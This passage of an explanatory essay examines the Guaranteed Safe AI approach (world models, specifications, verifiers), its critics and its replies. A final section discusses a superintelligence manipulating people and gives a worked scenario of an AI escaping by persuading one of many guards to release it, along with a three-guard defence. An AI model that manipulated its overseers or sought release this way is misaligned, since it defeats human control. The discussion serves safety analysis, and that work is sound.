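- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. It then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

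The world model can include everything that people and other complicated systems might do, rather than predict exactly what they will do. The verifier then has to check every possibility. For example, a self-driving car's model could allow for pedestrians moving in any direction at up to three metres a second. If the car needs two seconds to stop, it has to brake for anyone within six metres of the road ahead, and it will then avoid hitting people without predicting where any of them will go.

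A car this cautious would hardly move on a busy street. Its designers could let it go faster by assuming that pedestrians move more slowly, but then the proof would not cover someone who ran. A useful world model has to include everything that might realistically happen and exclude enough unrealistic possibilities for the AI to do its job.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A neural network that simulates the world in ways nobody understands ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Guarantees that hold in every possible world, and so need no world model, rank highest. One system could use models of different ranks, such as a very reliable model of its sensors and a weaker one of society.

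They also respond to the objection that chaos makes an accurate world model impossible. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will remain safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If ε is 1 in 1,000 and each step is a day, the guarantee is 69% after a year but only 2.6% after ten years. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is still 99.6% after ten years. A low figure means that the proof no longer provides much assurance. It doesn't mean that disaster is likely, since the world may be safe even when the model is wrong.

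Their second reply is that an AI capable of threatening humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because an AI could be dangerous while making only short forecasts and responding to events as they happened. It would also need only one of its attempts to succeed, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong until it expires.

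Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because people can then monitor whether the assumptions still hold and stop the AI if they do not.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the approach's two most substantial critics. Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the real world can rarely be translated into symbols without losing something important. Physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of rules from which a computer could derive everything. Even if they did, the initial conditions would be very hard to measure accurately enough to prove much about an AI acting in the world. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for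 decades.

Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a molecule cannot harm anyone would require a model of the human body that scientists are far from having. They do not know what about 40% of human RNA does, and some of the calculations would require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dickson also describes supporters of the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this was unfair, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm and a verifier can provide weaker assurances than a full proof. This answers the complaint about perfection, but a claim that the chance of harm is below one in a million still depends on the model being right, the problem Ord and colleagues described.

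Another supporter argued that if a system is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem ensures that a proof of its safety exists. But the theorem covers only statements that are true in every situation the assumptions allow. A car may be safe on a street because nobody there ever runs, but this can't be proved from assumptions that allow people to run.

Proving that a system is safe looks most promising where people have designed the environment themselves. Engineers build computer chips to follow exact rules, so a model of a program can be almost perfect, and a proof can rule out whole classes of software faults. A commenter on Ammann's essay who considered most of the proposal unworkable for now still thought that AI could help secure software in this way. Better AI would make proofs easier to find in every field, but in medicine or politics the main difficulty is getting the model right, and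 a correct proof based on a wrong model can create dangerous false confidence. The undecidability of harm is a smaller obstacle, since engineers can choose to use only systems they can prove safe.

### Whether unpredictable people are harder to manipulate

Unpredictability could also protect people from a hostile superintelligence. Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger argues that chaos in the brain soon makes any simulation of a person inaccurate. If so, a manipulative AI would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave. Those rules might work better than a detailed simulation, as past averages predict next month's weather better than a detailed forecast does.

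People have good rules of thumb about one another partly because they can imagine themselves in someone else's position. Heninger suggests that this works because human brains are organised in similar ways, so a machine with a very different structure might find it harder. Heninger also doubts that an AI could find an image or a sentence that triggered a precise response in a particular person. An AI would also fail to coerce someone by threatening to torture many exact simulations of them. The threat relies on the victim fearing that they are one of the simulations, and the AI could not make copies good enough to create that doubt.

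AI Impacts cautions that parts of the brain may not behave chaotically, and that even chaotic activity can have predictable statistics. It proposes checking how successful the most skilled human brainwashers have been, but had not done so at the time of writing. The results would show only what people can achieve, and a superintelligence might do better.

The main reply is that manipulation does not require a precise prediction. Advertisers cannot tell which customers will respond, but they can measure how many do and keep the version that works best. An AI in conversation could also use feedback, adjusting its approach as a con artist does. It might not even need to be very persuasive if it could try many people. Suppose that any one of 100 guards could release it, and that it has an independent 5% chance of persuading each of them. The chance that at least one gives in is

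1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%.

The same arithmetic that makes rare failures likely over a million decisions works in the AI's favour here. The AI may not be able to predict whether a particular guard will fail, but the more guards there are, the more likely it is that at least one will.

Ammann presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to handle systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI would not exploit it. The most cautious model would assume that any message might make a person do anything. That assumption would be hard to disprove, but no message would count as safe under it. The designers could instead limit the AI to outputs that a verifier can check without knowing how people will react, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of software.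 This would reduce the risk of manipulation, but the AI could no longer converse or give advice.

Another defence is to release the AI only if all three of its guards agree. If the AI had an independent 5% chance of persuading each one, it would succeed on average once in 8,000 attempts. But the guards would have to judge the request separately, because an argument that persuaded the first might also persuade the other two.
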